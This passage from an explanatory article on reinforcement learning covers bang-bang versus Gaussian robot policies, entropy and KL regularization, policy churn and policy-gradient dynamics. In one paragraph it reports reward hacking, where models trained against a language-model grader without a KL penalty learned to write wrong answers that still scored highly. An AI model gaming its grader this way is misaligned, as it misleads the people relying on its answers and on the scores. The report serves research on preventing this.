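Researchers who train simulated robots by reinforcement learning had noticed for some time that the robots often push their joints to the limits. Seyde and colleagues investigated how common this is and whether the robots perform worse because of it.

In most algorithms for such tasks, the policy is Gaussian. For each joint it outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the program draws the joint's action from that curve. Seyde and colleagues replaced the curve with a coin toss between the smallest and largest action, with odds that depend on the state. They did this in four quite different algorithms:

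- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns from its most recent experience
- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and earns a reward for randomness
- Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), which also reuses old experience
- DreamerV2, which learns a model of its surroundings from images

They tested all four on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks such as making a humanoid walk or a four-legged robot run. On most tasks, the policies limited to extremes did about as well as the Gaussian ones. This is roughly what the theory suggests, since six of the eight tasks have no action cost. The theory only approximates these simulations, though, because it assumes continuous time and no randomness.

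Bang-bang policies had problems on some tasks. One of the cart-and-pole tasks penalizes action, and there the bang-bang policy swings the pole up and balances it but keeps incurring the penalty because it can't choose a small action. SAC did worse with bang-bang policies on the cart-and-pole tasks, apparently because it settled on a policy too early. DreamerV2 with a bang-bang policy did poorly at spinning an object with a simulated finger, though its Gaussian version also had some difficulty with that task.

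Although the Gaussian policies could have chosen any action, they moved towards the extreme ones, most clearly in the finger, walker and four-legged tasks. In the cart-and-pole task, the Gaussian policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions close to zero to balance it.

Equal scores don't prove that extreme actions are best, because larger movements may help a bang-bang policy find good behaviour sooner, which could make up for its cruder control. To separate the two effects, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy finished Gaussian ones, so the copies didn't have to discover good behaviour themselves. Some copies were Gaussian, and others were bang-bang and learned from the original actions rounded to the extremes. The two kinds performed similarly on every task except the humanoid, so the original policies' intermediate actions contributed little on the other tasks.

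Seyde and colleagues also penalized actions in some tasks. Penalties for large actions and for abrupt changes made the Gaussian policies smoother, but the four-legged robot sometimes did worse on its original task. When rewards were also rare, the Gaussian policies and the policies limited to full forward, off or full reverse learned to do nothing, because that avoided the penalty. The bang-bang policies couldn't avoid it and went on to solve the tasks.

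They warn that these results don't carry over directly to real robots, where bang-bang control can waste energy and wear out the hardware. In the simulations, a body's inertia smooths out the jumps in force. Changing the simulated masses and friction or adding sensor faults affected the two kinds of policy about equally, but these tests were also simulated.

### What later work reports

In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) trained agents that start with two settings per joint and move to nine during training. Under a squared action cost, these agents matched or beat agents with a fixed set of two or nine settings, and their movements were at least as smooth as those of a standard algorithm with continuous actions. Bang-bang actions did not suit a robot arm whose controls set speed instead of force, because a jump in the command is then a jump in speed, with much less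 smoothing by inertia. The agent performed well on the arm only once it had finer settings. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) adds finer settings only where the agent's value estimates suggest that they would help.

Later results also make extreme actions weaker evidence that a policy is close to optimal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often trained policies use more than 95% of the maximum action. In the same humanoid maze task, the rate was 0.7% for one training method and 92.3% for another, so the difference came from the training method.

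One possible cause is a flaw in how Gaussian policies learn. The bell curve extends beyond the action limits, and the simulator replaces any action past a limit with the limit itself. The learning rule doesn't correct for this. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which concerns a legged robot on a skateboard, argues that the resulting error pushes the policy outwards, beyond the valid range. A policy may therefore end up at the limits even if intermediate actions would be just as good.

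Learning to use the extreme actions may also be easier than learning when to switch between them. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) reports that on a task whose best solution is bang-bang, ordinary SAC's 95th-percentile action was already about 97% of the maximum. A modification that pushed it further towards the limits increased its use of extreme actions in a small test problem but lowered its reward. The paper concludes that the difficulty lies in timing the switch, which for the cart would mean learning where the switching curve lies.

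Teams that work with real robots generally try to prevent bang-bang control. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) limits a humanoid robot's actions and penalizes exceeding the limits, partly to stop the policy from learning bang-bang control early in training. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), rapid oscillation in a robot's actions can greatly shorten the life of its components. But in *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025), a simple penalty on all actions made the agent's movements shrink towards zero as training went on, so the method penalizes only actions above a threshold.

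Some of this oscillation is not optimal switching. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces it to the agent's learned estimate of the value of its actions. The change in action that most raises this estimate can differ greatly between neighbouring states, so the policy's action changes sharply between them. The paper's method smooths the estimate instead of the policy, and the resulting actions are about as smooth as those from methods that constrain the policy directly.

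## What makes an optimal choice change gradually

A squared cost on action makes the best motor setting change gradually, because it makes the payoff strictly concave in the setting. The delivery robot has no halfway route between the safe one and the shortcut, but it can randomize. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, its expected payoff for a single parcel is

6 + q × (12p − 8)

This is a straight line in q, so the best q is 0 or 1 except at the tie. Adding a strictly concave term removes the jump, as the squared cost does for the motor. In reinforcement learning, the most common such term is a reward for randomness.

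### Entropy regularization

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If a policy takes action a with probability π(a), its entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) × log π(a)

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing, and highest when all actions are equally likely. For two actions the highest value is log 2, or about 0.69. Entropy regularization adds T × H to the payoff, where T is the temperature.

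Let D be the advantage of the shortcut, 12p − 8. The robot now chooses q to maximize 6 + qD + T × H. The slope of this in q is D − T × log(q/(1 − q)), which falls steadily as q rises and is zero at exactly one point:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−D/T))

With more than two actions, the probability of each is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its value. This is the softmax rule.

The probability of the shortcut is 10% when D is −2.2T and 90% when D is 2.2T, so D must rise by 4.39T to move it from 10% to 90%. With T = 0.5, this corresponds to p rising from 0.575 to 0.758. Raising p from 0.66 to 0.67, which moved a maximizer from never taking the shortcut to always taking it, now raises the probability of the shortcut from 46% to 52%.

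Randomness reduces the payoff. The robot could always take the better route and earn no entropy reward, so the payoff it gives up can't exceed the entropy reward it gets, which is at most T × log n for n options. For two routes, the most it can lose is lower, about 0.28T, or 0.14 per parcel when T = 0.5. According to Xu, the drawback for language models is less decisive output, with some probability going to flawed answers that score almost as well as the best ones.

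The softmax rule never gives an action zero probability. A maximizer with p = 0.30 never takes the shortcut, so its choices don't show how good it is at the shortcut. A softmax robot with T = 0.5 tries the shortcut about once in 6,600 parcels at p = 0.30 and about once in 600 at p = 0.40. The logarithm of the odds of taking the shortcut is (12p − 8)/T, which is linear in p, so an observer with enough records could predict the switch long before the shortcut became common.

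The rule also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the safe route is listed three times under different names. A maximizer would still switch to the shortcut at p = 2/3. Under this rule, all four options tie at that point, so the shortcut gets 25% instead of 50%, and its share doesn't reach half until p is about 0.71.

### How far a change in reward can move the policy

In a sequential problem, the agent also collects the reward for randomness in later steps. For the robot that works every day, with γ = 0.75 and T = 0.5, the share of shortcuts on days when it is sound passes 10% at p = 0.69, 50% at 0.761 and 90% at 0.83. The halfway point is slightly higher than the maximizer's switching point of 0.758 because the robot now loses a day's entropy reward as well as a day's pay when it spends a day in the workshop.

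Xu uses this setting to prove a general limit. Let δ be the largest change in any reward. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the policies agree there and 1 if they have no action in common. Xu's theorem is that in every state

total variation distance ≤ δ/(2T(1 − γ))

The proof starts like the one for long-run values without entropy. The value of a state is now T × log Σ exp(Q/T), a smoothed maximum, instead of the highest Q. Like the ordinary maximum, it changes by no more than the largest change in any Q, so the long-run values still change by at most δ/(1 − γ).

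The factor 1/(2T) comes from the softmax rule. At a tie between two actions, the probability of choosing one rises at a rate of 1/(4T) per unit of its advantage over the other. Raising one action's value and lowering the other's by the same amount changes the advantage by twice that amount, which doubles the rate to 1/(2T).

*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) finds the same pattern in a different problem, in which each member of a very large population responds to how the others are distributed over the states. The temperature doesn't appear in the bound on the change in long-run values. It enters only in the step from values to policy, where halving it doubles the bound on the change in policy.

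With T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor in Xu's theorem is 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 50. A reward change of 0.001 can therefore move at most 5 percentage points of probability, and a change of 0.01 at most 50. Above 0.02 the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the policy. With γ = 0.99, the same happens above 0.002. The policy is still continuous, but the theorem allows it to change almost completely within a very small range of rewards.

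Some problems come close to the limit. Suppose an agent with T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 must choose permanently between two jobs with equal pay, so it picks each with probability 50%. If the first job's pay rises by 0.001 a day and the second's falls by 0.001, the jobs differ in value by 0.02 and the agent picks the first with probability 55%. Changes of 0.01 raise that probability to 88%. If the agent could change jobs every day, changes of 0.01 would raise it only to 55%, because each choice would affect only one day's pay.

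Xu's theorem covers a model trained on several rewards at once, such as one for mathematics and one for safety, each weighted according to the text so far. In that case δ is the largest change in any of the rewards. The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change, which Xu acknowledges is a simplification.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers of language models usually start reinforcement learning with a model that already writes fluently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict which response they prefer. The second model's score then serves as the reward. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximizes this score alone may exploit errors in it, so training typically includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, often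 the starting one. The objective for a given prompt is

expected reward − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y runs over the possible responses, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of y, and β is the penalty weight. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₀.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the optimum and notes that it is unique because the objective is strictly concave:

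π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gave every response the same probability, this would be the softmax rule with T = β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

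Suppose there are two kinds of response, and every response of the second kind earns D more than every response of the first. Then

new odds of the second kind = old odds × exp(D/β)

The penalty therefore softens the switch and also moves it by β times the logarithm of the old odds. If the second kind starts with odds of one in a million, it reaches even odds only when its advantage is 13.8β. The change from 10% to 90% still spans 4.39β, but now runs from 11.6β to 16.0β.

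| Advantage, in multiples of β | Even odds at the start | One in a thousand | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 55% |
| 18 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98.5% |

If the delivery robot starts with odds of one in a thousand for the shortcut and β is 0.5, it doesn't use the shortcut for half its parcels until p is about 0.95. If it starts with odds of one in a million, it never uses the shortcut for half its parcels. Even if the shortcut always succeeded, its advantage would be only 4, which is 8 times β, and the robot would use it for 0.3% of parcels.

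A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, so six tokens with a probability of one in ten each make a phrase one in a million. Because any single long text is extremely improbable, behaviour depends on the combined probability of all the responses of one kind. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty accrues token by token, at roughly β × log(π/π₀) for each.

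The penalty also keeps responses with equal rewards in the same proportions as in the starting model, which is partly why Xu recommends it. It removes the jump in Xu's example of long and short reasoning. With β = 0.1, subtracting 0.00001 from the reward for each token multiplies the odds of using 200 tokens of reasoning rather than an equally reliable 2,000 by only 1.2.

Splitting an option into identical versions doesn't matter here either, provided the starting model splits the option's probability among them.

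Without the penalty, the optimum is a corner again. Korbak and colleagues point out that it puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and other tasks as signs that real training moves toward this optimum.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the team behind Kimi kept it to stabilize training.

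Their experiments support both decisions. They trained small models on school mathematics problems. When a rule checked the answers, the smallest model solved 52% of the test problems without the penalty and 44% with it. When another language model graded the answers, a larger model that solved 37.5% before training fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. The unpenalized models had learned to write answers that the grader scored highly even when they were wrong. They chose the penalty weight and other settings through a search, so these results are for a well-tuned penalty.

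### How the jump comes back

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number never changes a maximizer's choice, but it changes the choice of an agent with a fixed temperature, because the softmax rule depends on D/T. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the robot's payoffs were 600, 1,000 and −200 instead of 6, 10 and −2, and T stayed at 0.5, it would behave like the original robot with T = 0.005.

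| Temperature | Shortcut share goes from 10% to 90% | Share at p = 0.66 | Share at p = 0.67 | Most payoff lost per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | From p = 0.30, never reaches 90% | 49% | 50.5% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.575 to 0.758 | 46% | 52% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | p = 0.658 to 0.676 | 17% | 69% | 0.014 |
| 0.005 | p = 0.6658 to 0.6676 | Almost none | 99.97% | 0.0014 |

In the last row the share still changes continuously, but an engineer who tested the robot only at 0.66 and 0.67 would see a complete switch. A change therefore looks sudden when the steps between tested abilities are large compared with the width of the slope, which is 4.39T/12 for the robot.

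A longer horizon also increases the difference in total payoff between options. For an agent choosing permanently between two jobs, a difference of 0.01 a day adds up to a discounted total of 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.99. With T = 0.1, the agent chooses the better job with a probability of 73% in the first case and over 99.99% in the second.

Karwowski and colleagues treat a low temperature as high optimization pressure. In a small problem with two states and two actions, they plotted how the policy for each of a series of rewards changes as the pressure rises. Once the angle between two rewards is large enough, their policies end up at different corners.

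For language models, the limit as β falls to zero is slightly different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model could produce. A response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model becomes almost certain if it scores best and β is small enough, but a response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

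Developers can effectively lower β without meaning to when they use a training method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Each round multiplies the probabilities it starts from by exp(r/β), so the optimum after i rounds is the same as after a single round with penalty weight β/i, as Ackermann and colleagues derive. After ten rounds, a response with starting odds of one in a million reaches even odds at an advantage of 1.38β instead of 13.8β. The equivalence holds only for the optimum. In their experiments, weakening the penalty didn't match the results of replacing the reference model. They attribute the difference to the path that training takes.

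The jump can also return after training. Many chatbots apply the softmax rule, with a sampling temperature, to the finished model's scores for the next token. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token. If the robot chose its route this way, a gradual rise in the shortcut's share from 46% to 52% would become a switch from never taking the shortcut to always taking it.

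### Averaging over many situations

A group of maximizers can change gradually even though each of its members jumps. Suppose a company has many robots in different districts, and the safe route's payoff is spread evenly from 4 to 8 across them. A robot whose safe route pays s switches at p = (s + 2)/12, so the thresholds run from p = 0.5 to p = 0.83. Between those values, the share of robots taking the shortcut is

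3p − 1.5

The share of robots taking the shortcut rises by three percentage points for each 0.01 increase in p, for example from 48% at p = 0.66 to 51% at p = 0.67. If parcels get lost only on the shortcut, this step raises the fleet's losses from 16.3% to 16.8% of its parcels. Over the same step, a single robot with a safe payoff of 6 goes from losing none of its parcels to losing 33%.

In general, the share at any p is the fraction of robots whose thresholds lie below it, so the share rises over a range of p as wide as the spread of the thresholds. The fleet's average payoff also loses its kink, since its slope in p is 12 times the share, which rises steadily. The same averaging occurs within one robot if its parcels differ in value, because its choice jumps at a different p for each kind of parcel. Similarly, the cart's policy changed only in a thin strip of starting positions at a time.

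Economists call models of this kind random-utility models. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), Daniel McFadden writes that before the 1960s, economists who applied the theory of choice to data usually treated a whole market as one representative agent. McFadden instead studied individuals who choose between separate options, such as driving or taking the bus. In Access Magazine, he recalls the idea that the options' costs and other features set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, where people switch from one option to the other. He credits earlier work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone and by Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce.

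In his model, a person's payoff from an option is a part the economist can observe plus a random part the economist can't. Everyone chooses their best option. If the random parts are independent and follow the same bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the softmax rule gives exactly the share of people who choose each option, with T set by the spread of the random parts.

McFadden's model has the same mathematics as entropy regularization, although no agent in it needs to randomize. Data on choice shares alone therefore can't distinguish a population of agents that each randomize from a population of different agents that each jump between choices. To tell them apart, an observer would have to put the same agent in the same situation repeatedly.

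### Shared causes

Averaging makes the fleet's choice gradual only if the robots' thresholds differ at the same moment. Suppose the weather sets the safe route's payoff each day, anywhere from 4 to 8, and the payoff is the same for every robot. At p = 0.66, the shortcut's share over a year is still about 48%, but on any given day it is either 0% or 100%. If the payoff also varies between the robots' districts by up to 0.1 either way, the thresholds on a given day lie within 0.017 of one another, and the fleet switches almost as sharply as a single robot.

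Errors in estimating p also spread the switch out if each robot makes its own estimate. If the company estimates p once and sends the figure to every robot, they all switch together, possibly at the wrong value of p.

The robots can also influence each other's choices. Suppose the shortcut is snowy and each robot that uses it helps clear it, which adds 3 × (x − 0.5) to the shortcut's advantage, where x is the share of robots using it. Let T be 0.5, so that each robot's own response is gradual. When the share is near one half, an extra percentage point of robots on the shortcut raises its advantage by 0.03, which raises each robot's probability of taking it by about 1.5 points, so a small increase in the share keeps growing. If the robots respond to the share they see, that share climbs gradually to 21% as p rises to 0.684, then jumps to 96%. If p falls again, the share stays high until p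 is 0.649, where it drops from 79% to 4%.

The jump appears whenever the coefficient, here 3, is greater than 4T. With T = 0.8 the same fleet would change gradually, though steeply.

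## How training finds, delays or blurs the switch

So far, whether the delivery robot's choice jumps or slides near a tie has depended on which policy is best for a given objective. A program that learns by trial and error may end up with a different policy, because the result also depends on the algorithm, the starting point, the length of training and the actions the program happened to try.

Reinforcement learning has two main families of algorithms. Value-based methods estimate the long-run value of each action and mostly follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, in small steps that raise the expected reward. Many algorithms, such as PPO and SAC, combine the two.

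### Estimating a route's value by trial

Suppose the robot knows that the safe route is worth 6 but has to estimate the shortcut's value from its own deliveries, each of which yields 10 or −2. At p = 0.67, the shortcut's lead over the safe route is only 0.04. The average of n deliveries typically misses the true value by about 5.6/√n, so it takes about 20,000 deliveries to bring the error down to the size of the lead. At p = 0.75, where the lead is 1, it takes 27 deliveries.

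If many robots each make 10,000 trial deliveries and then take whichever route looks better, their separate estimation errors blur the switch across the group. About 8% choose the shortcut at p = 0.66 and 76% at p = 0.67.

These figures assume that the robots try the shortcut even when they expect it to be worse. If a robot instead always takes the route with the higher estimate, it will try the shortcut when its estimate for it is too high and correct the error, but when the estimate is too low, it never takes the shortcut and the error stays. These errors therefore delay a switch to a new action more than they hasten it.

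The usual remedy is to act at random occasionally. If the robot picks a route at random for 1% of its deliveries, it tries the shortcut about once in 200 deliveries, so 20,000 trials of the shortcut take about 4 million deliveries.

### Policy churn

In larger problems, a neural network estimates the values. Each training update uses a small batch of past experience but also shifts the estimates for situations outside the batch. If the shift in a situation is larger than the gap between the two highest estimated action values, the greedy action there can change, even though the rewards and the agent's abilities have not.

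Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the greedy action. They trained agents on 15 Atari games with two versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a value-based method. An update changed the greedy action in about 9% of situations with one version and 6% with the other. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the rate could still be about 5%.

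More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of situations. Their median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average situation changes about a million times.

Schaul and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time to find what causes churn. Training on a fixed set of data, or towards fixed targets, made little difference. A method that widens the action gap by lowering the estimated values of inferior actions reduced churn substantially, and replacing the deep network with a linear function of fixed features reduced it dramatically. They conclude that churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every situation.

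Much of the churn does no harm, because many situations in these games offer several ways to reach the same score. It also helps the agent explore. In many games, agents learned well without random actions because the greedy policy itself changed so often. Performance collapsed in most games when the agent took no random actions and also acted on an older copy of the network that was rarely updated.

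Churn makes it harder to recognize an indifference point in a trained agent. If someone changes the reward slightly, trains for a few more updates and finds different actions in a tenth of situations, the change in reward may not be the cause. A fair test would also measure how much the actions change when training continues with the same reward.

### Churn feeds on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied how these changes build up. A change in the estimated values alters the policy, which then alters the values that the next update aims for, so the errors can amplify each other over many updates.

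They also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, although these algorithms have a separate policy network instead of a greedy rule. PPO is designed to limit how far an update moves the probabilities of the actions in its current batch, but it doesn't limit changes in situations outside the batch. Churn also grew when they made PPO's networks larger. Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a second, unrelated batch. With networks four times wider than usual, the penalty raised PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to 4,900.

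Churn can also lead training to a worse policy. In a navigation task with several rooms, *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) reports that PPO settled unstably on a policy that always tried to go through the top rooms, even after noise had pushed the agent close to the bottom route, which it should then have taken. The paper traces this to the value network, which generalized wrongly between rooms. A variant held the policy fixed until its value estimates had settled, and it learned the best route.

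### A policy that changes in small steps

Policy-gradient methods can be studied exactly in a small case. Suppose the robot has a score for each route and takes the shortcut with probability q, which a softmax with temperature 1 computes from the difference between the scores. The robot earns no reward for randomness. As before, the shortcut's advantage is D = 12p − 8, and the expected payoff is 6 + qD.

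If the shortcut's score rises slightly, the expected payoff rises at the rate q(1 − q)D. If the safe route's score rises, the payoff falls at the same rate. Each training step moves the scores in proportion to these slopes, so the difference between them grows at the rate 2q(1 − q)D. The probability q rises by q(1 − q) per unit of that difference, and therefore

rate of change of q = 2q²(1 − q)²D

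Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 10,000 steps of size 0.1 make 1,000 units. Dividing by q²(1 − q)² and adding up over time gives

G(q now) = G(q at the start) + 2D × training time

where G(q) = 1/(1 − q) − 1/q + 2 log(q/(1 − q)).

If the robot starts with q = 0.01, it needs 47.4/D units of training time to reach 0.1, but only another 13.3/D to reach 0.9. Progress is slow at first because the robot rarely uses the shortcut, so raising the shortcut's score barely changes the average payoff. The share of parcels sent by the shortcut stays almost flat for a long time and then climbs quickly, although D never changes.

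The formula also predicts how the learned policy varies with D after a fixed amount of training. With 1,000 units of training and a starting share of 1%, the share is 10% when D = 0.047 and 90% when D = 0.061. The learned switch is therefore steep but continuous, and it comes later than a maximizer's switch at D = 0. Robots trained separately at p = 0.67 and p = 0.68 would use the shortcut for about 4% and 99.5% of parcels, respectively.

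| Share of shortcuts before training | Advantage at which share reaches 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0066 | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.0066 | 0.0133 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.513 |

The starting share moves the switch but doesn't change its width, which is 13.3 divided by the training time. Training ten times as long cuts both the delay and the width to a tenth, so the learned switch approaches the maximizer's jump with more training.

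Low starting odds matter much less when training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, an option with starting odds of one in a million needs only twice the payoff advantage that an option with odds of one in a thousand needs. Without the penalty, it needs about a thousand times the advantage for the same amount of training.

### When ability rises during training

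The robot's ability may also improve while it trains. The product of D and training time in the formula then becomes a running total of the advantage over time. Training while the shortcut is worse lowers q, and training after the shortcut becomes better must first reverse that decrease.

Suppose p starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for every 1,000 units of training, and q again starts at 1%. When p passes 2/3, the robot takes the shortcut for only about one parcel in 3,400. The shortcut's accumulated advantage after that point cancels its earlier disadvantage at p = 0.833. The share of parcels sent by the shortcut then climbs from 10% to 90% at about p = 0.836, while p rises by less than 0.001. By then the shortcut is worth 8.03, so the robot's average payoff jumps from about 6 to about 8.

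A maximizer would have switched when the options tied, with no jump in payoff. A sudden large gain in payoff can therefore come from slow learning, as well as from a jump in ability or in the available rewards.

### Actions the agent never tries

The calculation assumes that each step uses the exact slope of the expected payoff, but in practice the program estimates the slope from its own trials. A robot that starts by taking the shortcut 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never trying it in the first 100 parcels. If the chance of taking an action is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the program won't take it in 100,000 trials. Until the program tries an action, it has no evidence that the action is better.

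*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for whole situations. If training never starts in or reaches a situation, the slope for the scores there is zero, so the policy there never improves, even with exact slopes. For example, a robot that always takes the safe route gets no practice at choosing, when damaged, between going to the workshop and carrying on.

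Mei and colleagues prove that when training covers every situation, the payoff still missing after t steps of plain policy gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster. The two-route formula gives the same rate. Once q is close to 1, the robot loses about 1/(2t) per parcel after t units of training, whatever the value of D.

The constant in this result can be very large. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) cites a result by Li and colleagues that training can take an excessive number of steps, and explains that progress stalls when the best action's probability is close to zero. One remedy it describes is a penalty that grows sharply as any action's probability approaches zero.

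### Attracted to the second-best action

With three actions, training can first move away from the best one. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the actions have payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% on them gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. One that starts with 1%, 5% and 94% takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best action.

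In both cases the average payoff at the start is about 0.15, so the actions that pay 1 and 0.9 both pay well above average, and the one with the higher starting probability gains faster. In the slow case, the score of the second-best action initially rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one. Once the policy mostly takes the second-best action, the best action gains slowly because its advantage is only 0.1 and its probability is small, as in the slow part of the two-route calculation.

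If training had stopped after 1,000 steps, the two policies would have settled on different actions, despite having the same rewards and nearly the same starting point. Anyone who assumed that training had found the best policy would be wrong about one of them. That policy would lose about 0.1 in reward, the gap between the top two actions.

### Plateaus and sudden progress

In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues apply the same equation to an agent that faces two situations and earns 1 for the right action in each. If its network shares a weight between them, progress in one can undo progress in the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the right action in the two situations. Then

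rate of change of J₁ = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

Suppose a robot works in two districts, the shortcut is right in one and the safe route in the other, and a shared weight favours one route everywhere. If the robot chooses correctly 5% of the time in the first district and 50% in the second, training in the first district raises its success rate there at a rate of 0.0045, while training in the second lowers it at a rate of 0.0119. Performance in the first district therefore gets worse while the robot learns the second, and it starts to recover, from a very low level, only when the second is nearly learned.

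The total reward rises, stays almost flat for a long time, which Schaul and colleagues call a plateau, and then rises again. In about 20% of their runs that started from poor performance, the total at some point improved by less than 0.00001 per unit of training time. With eight situations and eight actions, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

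The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own scores, and also when the agent learned from random actions instead of its own choices. They also disappeared under supervised learning, where the program receives the right answer instead of a reward for its own attempt. In the two-route case with D = 1, raising q from 1% to 10% takes 1.25 units with supervised learning and 47.4 with policy gradient, because supervised learning doesn't have to wait for the agent to try the right action.

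These steps happen while the reward, the agent's ability and the best policy all stay the same, so a sudden change during training is not enough to show that the agent has passed an indifference point. It is uncertain how common ray interference is in complex tasks. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it could explain the plateaus on some Atari games, but note that some large systems show no visible plateaus.

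### How randomness shortens the delay

Rewarding randomness (entropy) makes the optimum change gradually, and it also speeds up learning. Mei and colleagues prove that with this reward the remaining shortfall shrinks exponentially with training time instead of as 1/t. In the two-route case, the reward replaces the shortcut's advantage D with D − T × log(q/(1 − q)), where T is the temperature and q is the probability of taking the shortcut. At q = 1% and T = 0.05, this adds 0.23 to the advantage. If D is 0.05, q then rises from 1% to 10% in about 200 units of time instead of 950.

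The drawback is that the robot then settles at a share of 73% instead of approaching 100%. Mei and colleagues obtained guarantees for removing the entropy reward once the policy has settled, but only partial results for lowering the temperature slowly.

Training without discounting, which is common for language models, is another reason to keep every action possible. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) describes a state in which an agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave permanently for a reward of −1. If it always stays, its total reward is 0. If it leaves with a probability of 0.001 at each step, it is certain to leave eventually, so its expected total is −1. The expected total therefore jumps as that probability rises from zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same policy would have an expected total of only about −0.09. Lee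 and Ryu prove that the total reward changes continuously with the policy as long as every action has some positive probability.

### Identical training, different behaviour

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end in different behaviour even if only their random numbers differ. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train three simulated cheetahs to run. One set off with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third began with a medium hop and then a larger jump.

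A high enough temperature provably keeps policies similar when training runs produce similar value estimates. If the value estimates of two softmax policies differ by at most d in a given situation, and both use a temperature of at least d/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies in that situation is at most 2κ. For example, if two robots disagree by up to 0.05 about what each route is worth, a temperature of 0.5 limits the divergence to 0.2.

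A single run doesn't show how much other runs would differ from it, so one method trains two value networks side by side and raises the temperature in situations where their estimates differ. The temperature falls as the estimates converge during training. On 18 simulated control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 with little loss of reward. Stronger settings brought the runs closer together but reduced the reward by about 5% with one base algorithm and over 10% with another.

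Raising the temperature everywhere works less well. In a small test, Hussing and colleagues gave the agent data on only part of the range of actions. At a temperature of 0.1, it learned to choose well within that part. At 0.15, it considered a wider range, including many actions it had no data on. The network overestimated the value of those actions, and the policy shifted towards them and away from the ones that actually gave high rewards.

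## Experiments: does learned behaviour jump as ability or reward changes?

Experiments on trained agents have to distinguish a jump in behaviour from a gradual change or a late switch. This is hard because two runs of the same algorithm on the same rewards can end in different behaviour. A good experiment therefore changes ability or reward in small steps and repeats the training at each step. Researchers rarely do both, because every repeat means training another agent.

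### Nine flawed rewards

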